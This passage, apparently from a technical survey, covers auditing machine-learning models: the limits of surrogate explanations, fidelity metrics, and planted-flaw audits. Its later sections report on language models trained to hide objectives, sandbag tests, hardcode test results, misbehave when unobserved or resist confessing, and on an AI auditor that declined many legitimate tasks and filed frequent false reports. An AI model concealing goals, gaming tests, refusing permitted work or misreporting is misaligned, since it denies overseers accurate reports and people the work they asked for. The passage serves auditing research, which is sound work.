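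To check a rule, the auditors need other cases from the same region, so the amount of data they need depends on the locality λ, which is the share of the population in the smallest region. If λ is 0.01, a sample of 1,000 people will include about 10 from that region. If λ is one in a million, the sample will almost certainly include nobody from that region except the person who received the explanation.

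Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that no auditing method can avoid this problem. When the auditors want a precise estimate, they need at least on the order of 1/λ cases. With fewer, there is always some model and some set of simple explanations for which their estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. The paper also gives a method that works with a number of cases on the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

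where ε₁ is the relative error the auditors accept in γ, and ε₂ is the error they accept in the estimated share. With λ = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and ε₁ = 0.1, the second term is already a million.

The region an explanation covers can become extremely small when a model has many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show this with data on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, where the model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. For a case on the outer sphere, a linear rule fits a large region poorly because the spheres curve away from it. The rule is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 10 features, that is at most one person in 19,683. With 20, it is at most one in 1.2 billion, which is too few for any bank to check the rule on its own customers.

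The spheres are an artificial example, and real data may be easier to audit. The proofs do not cover SHAP, whose explanations do not specify a region where they apply. The difficulty comes mainly from having to wait for real cases to fall inside the region. An auditor who can query the model could invent 1,000 cases inside a region and estimate the rule's error there to within about 3 percentage points, however small the region is. The invented cases would have to resemble people who might apply.

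### When the audited party chooses the explanation

A genuine explanation can also be selective. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank answering an applicant who may sue. The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the exact model, and it can defend many different choices as reasonable.

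In their experiments on a German credit dataset, an opaque model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person, and a bank could give an applicant any of them. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but could have quite different SHAP values for a patient on whom they agreed. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP values of a classifier that was 96 per cent accurate were hard to distinguish from those of the same type of classifier trained on random labels.

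Full access to the code and training data would expose an explanation the bank had made up, but it would not show which of several reasonable explanations was right. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single right explanation. Researchers have also shown that surrogates can hide discrimination.

Bordt and colleagues say that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates on the examiner's own dataset. This is sound advice when the examiner already knows what to test. An examiner who doesn't may find something to suspect by running an explanation method independently, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with their newsgroup classifier, and can then check the suspicion with queries.

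### Proving that a computation took place

Cryptography lets outsiders verify some things about a model they can't see. The company that runs the model first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters that ties the company to one set of weights without revealing them. When it later sends someone a decision and an explanation, it attaches a zero-knowledge proof. The recipient can then check, without seeing the weights, that the committed model produced the decision and that a stated explanation method with stated settings produced the explanation.

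The company then can't invent an explanation or secretly use a different model for one customer. It can still choose a method or background data that makes the model look good, unless somebody fixes those choices in advance, including any random numbers the method uses. The proof also doesn't remove the limits on attribution. A correctly computed SHAP value of +0.2 for income doesn't show whether earning more would help.

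Producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the model, so the technique suits a credit model better than a large language model. Where that much computation is practical, an auditor may do better to ask for a proof about the decisions themselves. For example, the auditor could make up 1,000 test applicants, and the company could prove what the committed model decided for each one. The auditor could then compare the approval rates without relying on an explanation.

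## Measurements of how well surrogates match their targets

Proofs establish how badly a surrogate can fail, but an auditor has to measure how well a particular one matches its target. *Unifying VXAI* sorts the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, and finds no consensus on when to use which and no established threshold for a good score. A fidelity of 94 per cent therefore means little unless the auditor states which measure and inputs produced it.

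### Overall agreement

For decisions, most researchers use the agreement rate. For scores they have more choice, and it can change the verdict. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) uses a relative error in place of R²:

fidelity = 1 − average of |target score − surrogate score| / max(|target score|, |surrogate score|)

Suppose the target gives one applicant a 2 per cent risk of default and the surrogate gives 1 per cent. That applicant contributes a fidelity of 0.5. If the target gives another applicant a 50 per cent risk and the surrogate gives 60 per cent, that applicant contributes 0.83, although the error is ten times as large in percentage points. The first error would barely lower R². A surrogate can therefore score poorly on one measure and very well on the other, and relative error is the better choice only if small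 risks matter to the auditor.

A score also needs something to compare it with. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, borrows a formula from weather forecasting:

skill = 1 − surrogate's mean squared error / reference's mean squared error

The surrogate's error and the reference's error are both measured against the target's outputs. R² is the special case in which the reference always gives the target's average output on the test inputs. A negative skill means the surrogate does worse than the reference. An auditor can choose a tougher reference, such as the best one-question rule, because there is little reason to read a tree of 20 questions that barely beats a single question.

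Many surrogates have an advantage on these tests because they are fitted to optimise the same measure that researchers then use to judge them. *Unifying VXAI* warns that a metric may stop being a reliable check once someone optimises for it. Testing on new inputs can show whether a surrogate has memorised its training cases, but not whether the measure leaves something out.

### A close match that loses the accuracy gain

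Fidelity does not measure whether the target's predictions are correct. *Faithful to What?* studies this with neural networks that predict a number and linear surrogates that imitate them. Its linearity score is the R² of the linear surrogate that best matches a network's predictions. A network with a score near 1 computes something close to a weighted sum of its inputs. For each dataset, the paper compares the network and its surrogate with a baseline linear model fitted directly to the real outcomes.

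The first dataset is artificial, with outcomes equal to x sin x plus noise for x between −4 and 4. The network reached an R² of 0.98 on the outcomes, while both linear models scored about zero. The linearity score was −0.01, as expected for a curve that no straight line fits.

On the second dataset, which contains medical insurance charges, the linearity score was 0.92, so the surrogate matched the network closely. But it predicted the real charges less accurately than the baseline, an ordinary linear model. The R² was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for the baseline and 0.67 for the surrogate.

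Some of that loss was inevitable, because no linear function can predict the charges better than the best linear fit to them. A linear surrogate therefore loses whatever accuracy the network gained by being nonlinear. The further drop from 0.78 to 0.67 is odd. If both linear models were least-squares fits to the same large sample, these figures would imply that a linear correction could raise the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98, and medical bills are unlikely to be that predictable. A small test set or some difference in the fitting may explain part of the drop.

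An auditor who wants to know what the insurer's network computes can rely on the 0.92, which measures how well the surrogate copies the network, including its mistakes. The 0.67 is a problem if the auditor uses the surrogate's coefficients to explain what drives real medical costs, or advises the insurer to replace the network with the surrogate. Neither figure shows where the surrogate misses the remaining 8 per cent of the variation in the network's output. If most of it concerns smokers, the surrogate misdescribes how the network treats them.

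The figures for the third dataset, on Californian house prices, are broken down by income. The networks were trained only on the middle 80 per cent of the income range. The linearity score was about 0.65 both there and in the richest tenth, but the network's typical error in predicting prices rose from 0.52 to 0.93, while the surrogate's rose only from 0.72 to 0.84. The surrogate went from clearly worse than the network to better with almost no change in fidelity, so fidelity did not indicate that the network had become unreliable. In the poorest tenth, the linearity score fell to 0.29, which means the surrogate no longer describes the network there. This matters even to an auditor who has no interest in house prices.

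### Agreement by group

An average over everyone can hide poor fidelity for some people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each of four datasets, covering incomes, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They explained each model with LIME, SHAP, a small decision tree and an additive model that sums a separate curve for each feature.

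One study used two measures of how a surrogate's fidelity differs between groups. The first is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity for the group where it is lowest, and the second is the average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) later adopted both.

The gaps were largest for neural networks. On the bar exam data, LIME's fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below its average, and the two global surrogates fell short by 11.5 and 13.5 points. On the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women. On the intensive care and reoffending data, however, the gaps between groups were under 3 points for every method in the paper's tables. The worst-served group was not always the smallest, so an auditor cannot rely on group size to decide which group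 to check.

SHAP showed no gap when it used every feature, because its contributions add up to the model's output by construction. When the researchers restricted it to fewer features, as people often do to make an explanation readable, it showed gaps too.

Balagopalan and colleagues also proved how these errors affect a fairness audit. Take the difference in average output between two groups, such as the difference in approval rates between men and women. Then

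surrogate's difference − target's difference = mean error for men − mean error for women

where each error is the surrogate's output minus the target's. The signs matter. Suppose a target approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The surrogate wrongly refuses 10 of the approved men and wrongly approves 10 of the refused women. Its fidelity is 90 per cent for each group, so neither fidelity measure finds a gap. But it approves 50 men and 50 women, and a 20-point difference has vanished.

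An auditor who judges fairness from a surrogate should check the signed errors in each group. It is simpler to compare the target's decisions directly, as Bordt and colleagues recommend, because the auditor already has them from fitting the surrogate.

Better training reduced the gaps between groups only in some cases. Balagopalan and colleagues refitted LIME's surrogates with more weight on the cases the surrogates had got wrong, which reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets. Giving a decision tree equal numbers of examples from each group made little difference on most of the datasets.

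### Agreement near one case

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) describes the choice of neighbourhood as a key problem for local surrogates. This choice affects the measured fidelity as well as the explanation, and a wide neighbourhood can make a surrogate look more faithful than it is. Burger trained a neural network on an artificial dataset with two features and chose 50 points where the network's probability was close to 0.5. For each point, Burger fitted a surrogate to 3,000 altered copies and tested it on 4,500 others. Burger measured the surrogate's skill against a constant prediction, the network's average output over the copies used for fitting.

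| Distance from the case | Share of test copies | Mean squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All copies | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The surrogate's overall error is half its error close to the case, because most of the copies landed far away, where the surrogate did better. At the 50 points themselves, the surrogate missed the network's probability by 0.19 on average. Where the network gave 0.50, the surrogate might give 0.31 or 0.69. Burger picked points on the boundary between the two classes and spread the copies over much of the dataset, so the gap between the overall and local errors is probably larger than usual. An auditor can easily reveal this gap by reporting the error at the case itself next to the average.

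Some of the altered copies may also be impossible. Burger generated copies of American census records by adding random noise to five numerical features, including capital gains and losses. About 73 per cent of the copies broke a physical constraint, mostly because a gain or a loss became negative. This rate is expected, since most people have neither gains nor losses and noise makes each zero negative half the time, so at least one of the two becomes negative in three cases out of four. Preserving the correlations between features did not help, but resampling real records from similar people produced no violations. A fidelity score based on impossible records may be accurate, but only for people who cannot exist.

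Even with realistic copies, surrogates with nearly the same fidelity can give different explanations. Burger used LIME's fitting procedure to explain a random forest's predictions for 250 census records, varying only how the copies were drawn from similar people. Shuffling the columns, which breaks up combinations such as age and marital status, changed the top-ranked feature in 16 to 20 per cent of cases, while drawing a second sample in the original way changed it in 8 per cent. The surrogates' errors on real neighbours stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, so an auditor could not use fidelity to choose between these explanations.

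### Agreement of attributions

An auditor can compare how a surrogate and its target reach their outputs, as well as the outputs themselves. The German research centre DFKI lists two ways to do this in its online catalogue of metrics. The first is to compute attributions for both models on the same inputs and count how many of the top features they share. The second is to find the smallest input change that reverses each model's decision and see how similar the two changes are. The first method depends on the attributions, so a poor choice of background data for SHAP could make the models look more alike than they are.

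This kind of comparison matters most when the surrogate is a large model. Outsiders cannot read the activations of a closed language model, whose developer keeps the weights private, so researchers often study an open one and hope the findings also hold for the closed one. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, a paper from Meta, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how far they do.

The study covers eleven models in four families: four Llama models from Meta, four Qwen models from Alibaba, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from Google. The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage that contains the evidence. For each question, the researchers calculated the log-odds of the model's answer:

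ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false)

They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how far the log-odds fell. This drop is the sentence's attribution. For example, if a model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 and "false" 0.1, the log-odds of "true" are 2.2. If deleting a sentence changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the log-odds fall to 0.4, so the sentence's attribution is 1.8.

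Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation (r²) between two models' log-odds over all questions. Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between their attributions over all 27,516 deleted segments. A squared correlation is a less strict test of agreement than R², because r² would be 1 even if one model's log-odds were always twice the other's.

For pairs of an open surrogate and a closed target, the median prediction fidelity was 0.67 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.40. The highest attribution fidelity was 0.56. "Closed" here means the researchers reached the model only through an online service, and three of the six closed targets were Llama models whose weights are public. Without the pairs in which both models were Llamas, the medians were 0.66 and 0.39.

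Random variation does not explain the low attribution fidelity. Repeat runs of the models were consistent enough to allow a fidelity of at least 0.91 for any pair. Deleting single words instead of sentences made agreement much worse, with a median of 0.13 between open and closed models.

### Holding the correct answer fixed

Chlenski and colleagues show that much of the 0.67 comes from both models answering correctly. The difference between 0.67 and 0.40 is therefore not clear evidence that the models agree on answers but not on reasons.

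Suppose two models both have average log-odds of +2 on questions whose answer is true and −2 on questions whose answer is false. Around those averages, each model's log-odds vary independently of the other's, with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the two models' log-odds is then zero within each group of questions. Over all the questions together, the correlation is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, which gives a prediction fidelity of 0.64, only because both models' log-odds depend on the answer.

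Attributions escape most of this effect. Each one is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so anything that raises both of them cancels out. These are the medians for open surrogates and closed targets:

| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Answer is true | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Answer is false | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Answer is true, both models correct | 0.19 | 0.53 |
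| Answer is false, both models correct | 0.15 | 0.49 |

Once the answer is fixed, the gap nearly closes, and it reverses among questions that both models get right. The last two rows need some care, because selecting questions where both models lean the same way removes much of the variation that prediction fidelity measures. Still, the table is evidence against a sharp contrast between answers and reasons. An attribution fidelity of 0.40 is low by itself, so it would be risky to rely on an open model alone to tell a closed model's user which sentence decided an answer.

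Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Among the 55 pairs of models, the ones with higher prediction fidelity nearly always had higher attribution fidelity (rank correlation 0.94).

### Why attention patterns mislead

An auditor can inspect an open surrogate's attention weights, which show how much each part of the prompt feeds into the final token. But an open model's attention weights explained only about 0.1 per cent of the variation in a closed model's attributions, even though the open models' weights agreed closely with one another, with a median r² of 0.90.

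Part of the reason is that attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a sentence pushed the model towards "true" or "false". When the researchers ignored direction and looked only at the size of each effect, average attention explained 20 per cent of the variation across all pairs. Some of that came from the question itself, which receives a lot of attention and has a large effect. For sentences of the passage alone, the figure was about 14 per cent.

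The geometry of the last layer fills in more of the explanation. Deleting a sentence shifts the model's final activations by some vector Δz, and

attribution = length of Δz × length of v × cos(angle between Δz and v)

where v is the direction that separates "true" from "false". Suppose v has length 1 and a deletion shifts two models' activations by the same length, 10. If the angle is 60 degrees in the first model and 120 degrees in the second, the attributions are +5 and −5. At 90 degrees the attribution would be zero, however large the shift. Among the open models, the lengths agreed well (a median r² of 0.84) and the angles poorly (0.20). Some of the agreement on length came from the instructions at the start of the prompt, whose removal disturbs every model. On passage sentences alone it was 0.60.

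So white-box data from a surrogate can be weaker evidence about a closed model than a plain deletion test on the closed model itself. The deletion test needs only output probabilities, but Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 family because neither gives users token probabilities. An auditor could estimate them by asking each question many times, at much greater cost, but the study did not try this. It also did not cover free-form answers, and all the models in it date from 2025 or earlier.

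### When a cheaper model can stand in

The medians also obscure cases where a surrogate works well. Chlenski and colleagues looked for such cases by measuring how strongly the surrogate's answer depended on a single sentence. In the third of questions where Qwen 2.5-14B relied most on one sentence, the most influential passage sentence was the same for it and GPT-4o 82 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent on the other questions. Some of that agreement is easy to achieve, since choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched 63 per cent of the time in the same third. The surrogate's confidence in its answer did not predict whether the two models would have the same most influential sentence.

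The method works worst on the target's mistakes. When a closed model answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, the two models picked the same sentence only 40 to 49 per cent of the time, even in the favourable third.

In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used cheap language models to produce LIME and SHAP explanations for expensive ones. LIME typically needs about 1,000 queries per explanation, so explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers would cost over $100. Explanations from the cheap models were more than 90 per cent as faithful as those computed from the expensive model, and cost 88 per cent less.

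They reach this figure only after two rounds of screening. First, a statistical test on up to 50 sample inputs has to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that the cheap model's explanations keep at least 90 per cent of the fidelity of the expensive model's explanations on that task. For example, if an explanation computed from GPT-4o predicts GPT-4o's answers to altered prompts with a fidelity of 0.70, one from the cheap model needs at least 0.63. Then, for each new input, the two models have to give the same answer.

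The two studies are therefore compatible. Liu, Yu and colleagues measure how well an explanation predicts the target model's answers when words are missing, using only inputs where the models already agree. Chlenski and colleagues compare the effect of each sentence, using all inputs. The first measure is enough for trimming a long prompt, which is one of the uses that Liu, Yu and colleagues tested. An auditor investigating why a model failed needs the sentence-level comparison, and needs it to include inputs on which the models disagree.

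### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

The measurements described so far apply only to the inputs they were made on. Auditors often want to know what a model will do in untested conditions, and a surrogate that matches it well in familiar conditions may not help. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers that learned to close brackets.

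The training data consisted of strings such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open, which it does in its second attention step. The researchers used 1,000 training examples to simplify that step in two ways. One kept only the few directions in which its internal vectors varied most. The other replaced each vector with the nearest of a few typical ones.

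With only four directions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100 per cent of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. An auditor who trusted the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handled new patterns.

A third simplification, which used no data, put all of the attention on the single highest-scoring token. It matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than any in training. On those strings, the original closed about 75 per cent of brackets correctly and the simplified version did slightly better, so this time an auditor would have overestimated the model. Auditors therefore can't correct for the error by assuming that it always goes in the same direction.

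Friedman and colleagues think the data-based versions failed because they kept only coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. That is often enough for familiar strings, but the model needs finer distinctions for new ones. Those distinctions account for little of the variation in the training examples, so the simplification discards them.

The researchers found a similar gap in slightly larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement did not fall on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next. It fell most where the model had to repeat a name used earlier. When the researchers simplified one attention head, a component that copies earlier text, agreement on repeated names was 75 per cent in Java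 and as low as 61 per cent in an unfamiliar language. The models were tiny, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit would do more damage.

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which auditors use on large models. These tools learn their features from activations on a particular body of text. On a different kind of text, such as text in another language, the activations may vary in directions that the features cannot represent.

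A two-dimensional case shows the effect. Suppose that all activations on the training text lie along a horizontal line, and the tool learns that one direction. On new text the line is tilted by 30 degrees. The tool can rebuild only the horizontal part of each activation, and loses sin²(30°), or a quarter, of its squared length. Lim and colleagues prove a general version:

a × Δ² / 2 ≤ extra loss ≤ b × Δ² / 2

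Here Δ is the distance between the directions the tool covers and those that matter most on the new text, and a and b depend on how the new activations are spread. The extra loss is how much more activation the tool loses than the best possible choice of the same number of directions would. If a is above zero, any mismatch causes extra loss. The theorem is about lost activation, which is not quite the same as naming the wrong cause.

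Lim and colleagues also propose a repair that needs only a sample of activations from the new text, with no labels or retraining. It rotates the tool's directions to fit the new activations, then adjusts them slightly. It does not change the part of the tool that decides which features are active. The repaired tools did at least as well as tools retrained on the new text in tests of whether removing features had the expected effect on the model's output.

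After the repair, the same features are active as before, but each stands for a somewhat different direction in the model, so a label written for the old version may no longer be right. An auditor would have to check the labels again on the new text before relying on them.

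## Tests with planted flaws

Even a high fidelity score doesn't show that an auditor has drawn the right conclusion. To mark a conclusion such as "this model underestimates the risk for women with a severe stroke", researchers need a model whose faults they already know. The simplest way to get one is to put a fault in on purpose. The test then has four steps:

1. Build a model with a known defect, such as a wrong prediction for one group of patients or a habit of flattering users.
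2. Give it to an auditor who does not know the defect, mixed with clean models if possible.
3. Let the auditor investigate with a fixed set of tools and report any faults.
4. Compare the report with the answer key. Naming the defect is a hit, and reporting a fault that the model doesn't have is a false alarm.

Running the same audit with and without a tool gives the tool's uplift, the difference it makes to the auditor's success.

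Marks and colleagues (2025) made the first prominent use of this design on a language model, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams with different levels of access then investigated the model blind. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder was one way to find it, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026).

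Four teams and one model are too few to show how much any tool contributed, because the teams differed in skill as well as access. The result also doesn't extend to every kind of secret. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that in a later game, one side trained models to deliberately underperform on tests, and ten detection methods failed to identify them reliably.

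People cannot repeat a test with a planted flaw once they know what the flaw is. Most recent tests therefore use a language model as the auditor, which can repeat the test because each run starts with no memory of the last.

### A blind audit of stroke models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, built their test from the records of a trial with 19,435 stroke patients. They trained four kinds of model (logistic regression, explainable boosting machine, boosted trees and neural network) to predict two outcomes from 25 clinical inputs. This gave them eight clean models. From each they made three flawed copies by adding a term to the output:

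f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

Here f(x) is the clean model's log-odds for patient x, and δ(x) is the flaw. A δ of −1.0 lowers a predicted risk from 50 per cent to 27 per cent.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could only send invented patients to a model and receive the log-odds. Its prompt included instructions to look for the three kinds of problem in this table, but no mention of planted flaws.

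| Kind of flaw | Example | What counted as a hit | Runs with a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk too low for a subgroup | −1.0 for women with visual field loss | A group that overlaps the true one by at least half, and a shift of −0.5 or lower | 24 of 24 |
| Reversed risk factor | Drowsiness lowers the predicted risk | The name of the factor | 21 of 24 |
| Implausible step | −1.0 above a systolic blood pressure of 179 | The input, the direction and roughly the right cut-off | 24 of 24 |

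Overlap here means the number of patients in both groups divided by the number in at least one. Liu and Yang fixed these rules before any run, and a program applied them. Also before the first run, they protected the blinding by removing the part of the tool's error messages that could expose the code that added the flaw. After the runs, they checked the auditor's calls and found none that had tried to look inside the tool.

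GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Its three runs on each model always agreed, so they count as 24 results, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is 80 to 99 per cent. All three misses were on one logistic regression, which had the smallest planted reversal.

A conventional script that Liu and Yang wrote for the job found all 24 flaws. It had some advantages, because the researchers knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors, which GPT-6 Astra had to supply from its own knowledge. But a hospital that knows which faults to look for can write a similar script. A language model would be more useful for finding faults that nobody had thought to list, and this test doesn't cover those because the prompt named the three kinds.

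Access to the weights hardly mattered, as Liu and Yang (2026) had already found in *Computation, not weight access*, using networks trained on simulated patients. With a tool for running calculations, GPT-6 Astra found what the researchers had planted in all 39 runs, even when the network had 38,401 weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on clean networks. It did equally well whether the tool returned only predictions or also held the weights. When the auditor had the weights in its prompt but could not run calculations, it became unreliable at about 3,500 weights. This agrees with Goyal and colleagues' finding that extra queries can help an auditor more than deeper access.

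One simulated network was trained on records that missed some deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. GPT-6 Astra identified this group almost exactly in all six runs with the calculation tool. A script found nearly the same group in less than a second, but put the age cutoff at 70.

The wording of the instructions affected the results more than access did. With only the system instruction "Answer the user's request" and no calculation tool, the auditor declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved finding or repairing a flaw. One reason it gave was that nobody can say a group's risk is "too low" without a reference to compare it with. Liu and Yang then told it to choose the most defensible reference and carry on, and it declined none of 24 tasks. A low success rate in a planted-flaw test can therefore reflect how the researchers posed the task.

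### False alarms

In the stroke audit, GPT-6 Astra reported far more problems than Liu and Yang had planted. They could check 1,089 of its reports against the models, and 60 per cent of those failed, compared with the 10 per cent at most that they had expected. To pass, a reported subgroup or step had to shift the model's average output by at least 0.25 in log-odds, and a reported reversal had to hold on average.

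Of the 655 failed reports, 412 described real effects that were too small to pass, nearly all of them small steps in tree-based models, which produce steps by construction. Another 79 were true of some patients but not on average. The remaining 164, or 15 per cent of all checkable reports, described things that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. That 15 per cent is a better estimate of how often the auditor was simply wrong than the overall failure rate of 60 per cent, which is closer to how often it wasted the reader's time. Liu and Yang devised this breakdown after seeing the results, and they set no minimum size for an effect to count as real.

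The auditor listed at least one fault in 21 of 24 runs on the clean models, so a listed fault is weak evidence that a model is flawed. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw and the auditor lists a fault for every flawed model. By Bayes' theorem, a listed fault then raises the chance of a serious flaw only from 10 per cent to about 11.

The order of the list is more informative for flawed models, where the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But in 11 of the 21 runs on clean models, the first item described something that wasn't there. Liu and Yang suggest letting the language model propose faults and having a program check each one on the audited model before a person reads it. This is sensible because the checks need only more queries.

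Clean controls are just as important for language models. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers, and paired each with a control without the hidden behaviour. They tried ten prompting tricks meant to draw the behaviour out. The tricks produced it about as often in the controls as in the flawed models, so without controls, those responses would have looked like successful detections.

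### Whether 128 terms are simple

GPT-6 Astra also wrote a surrogate for each stroke model. These surrogates had a mean R squared of 0.976, against 0.959 for the kind an analyst would typically fit, but they were much longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42.

A surrogate of 128 terms is short compared with the boosted trees it imitates, and a program can easily test it, but a person can't read it as easily as a scorecard. It has about five terms for each of the 25 inputs. The effect of age, for example, may be split among a linear term, several hinges and products with other inputs, so a reader would have to add up many terms to learn how the model uses age. Liu and Yang concede that a clinician could not understand such a surrogate at a glance. The prompt told the auditor to use as many terms as it needed, so the study doesn't show how much accuracy a surrogate of 20 terms would lose.

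The surrogate's length does not guarantee that it includes the flaw, either. Its terms could combine at most two inputs, but one planted flaw lowered the risk only for patients who had all three of a particular stroke syndrome, a language deficit and visual field loss. These patients made up 7 per cent of the total. If the model's log-odds had a variance of 2, an otherwise perfect surrogate could omit this flaw and still have an R squared of about 0.97. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw but reported it in a separate list of problems, which was more useful to an auditor than the surrogate.

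An accurate surrogate also reveals little about patients. The auditor found 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, but only 11 per cent of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent for random pairs of inputs. The models had learned a good deal of noise, which an accurate surrogate reproduces.

### AuditBench

It is much harder to write a script that covers every likely fault for a language model, which accepts any text, than for a stroke model with 25 named inputs. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools for this harder problem. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. All were trained not to disclose their behaviour when asked.

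The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target model, and the researchers add one tool at a time. At the end it submits ten guesses, and another language model decides whether any of them describes the hidden behaviour. Each success rate below comes from 16 runs per model.

| What the agent has besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three ways to change how the target responds | 34.5–35.0% |
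| The same three, with a helper model writing many prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three ways are to force the target's answer to begin with chosen words, to have it write the user's next message, and to have it continue plain text outside a conversation. They didn't help on their own, but they worked much better when a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts and returned all the responses at once. For example, when the target wrote the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to discover the favouritism.

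White-box tools helped on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent when the target had learned its behaviour from documents describing that behaviour and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. When the training against confession was stronger, they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse on average than chat alone. Activation oracles and one kind of steering did best. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little overall, with some exceptions. For example, on one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the autoencoder's features raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. Activation oracles raised them to 14, and two of the black-box tools with a helper raised them to 15.

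These scores include no penalty for false alarms. An agent that makes one correct accusation and nine false ones counts as fully successful, although the false ones might make it less useful to a company.

### Tools that show evidence and agents that miss it

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools' outputs separately from the agent, by having a language model judge whether they contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well in this test did not help the agent.

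In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain version of text completion, the agent never called it. When the agent could choose the first words of the target's answer, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway.

A tool can also distract the agent from better work. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Steering models towards honesty was worse, because it made them admit to faults they didn't have. Agents followed these false leads, which is probably why the success rate fell by 13 points.

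In other cases the agent saw good evidence and still failed to form the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Recognising that evidence fits a known answer is much easier than thinking of the answer. Researchers who judge a tool by whether they can find in its output a secret they already know will therefore overrate it.

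The size of the gap depends on the agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one might use the same tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help from a well-designed tool.

Shenoy and colleagues later developed an add-on that makes a model describe its own behaviour in words, which reduces the need for interpretation. They trained it using hundreds of models with known planted behaviours. In their comparison on AuditBench, the agent succeeded 59 per cent of the time with this add-on, 53 per cent with the next best tool and 44 per cent with the best white-box tool. They also tried it on a reconstruction of the model from Marks and colleagues' game. That model's descriptions included 16 of its 52 planted habits, but never the aim behind them, which was to please reward models. On two models that deliberately underperformed, 33 per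 cent of the descriptions mentioned such behaviour, but so did 15.8 per cent on similar models that did not underperform, which is a high rate of false alarms.

### The elicitation confounder

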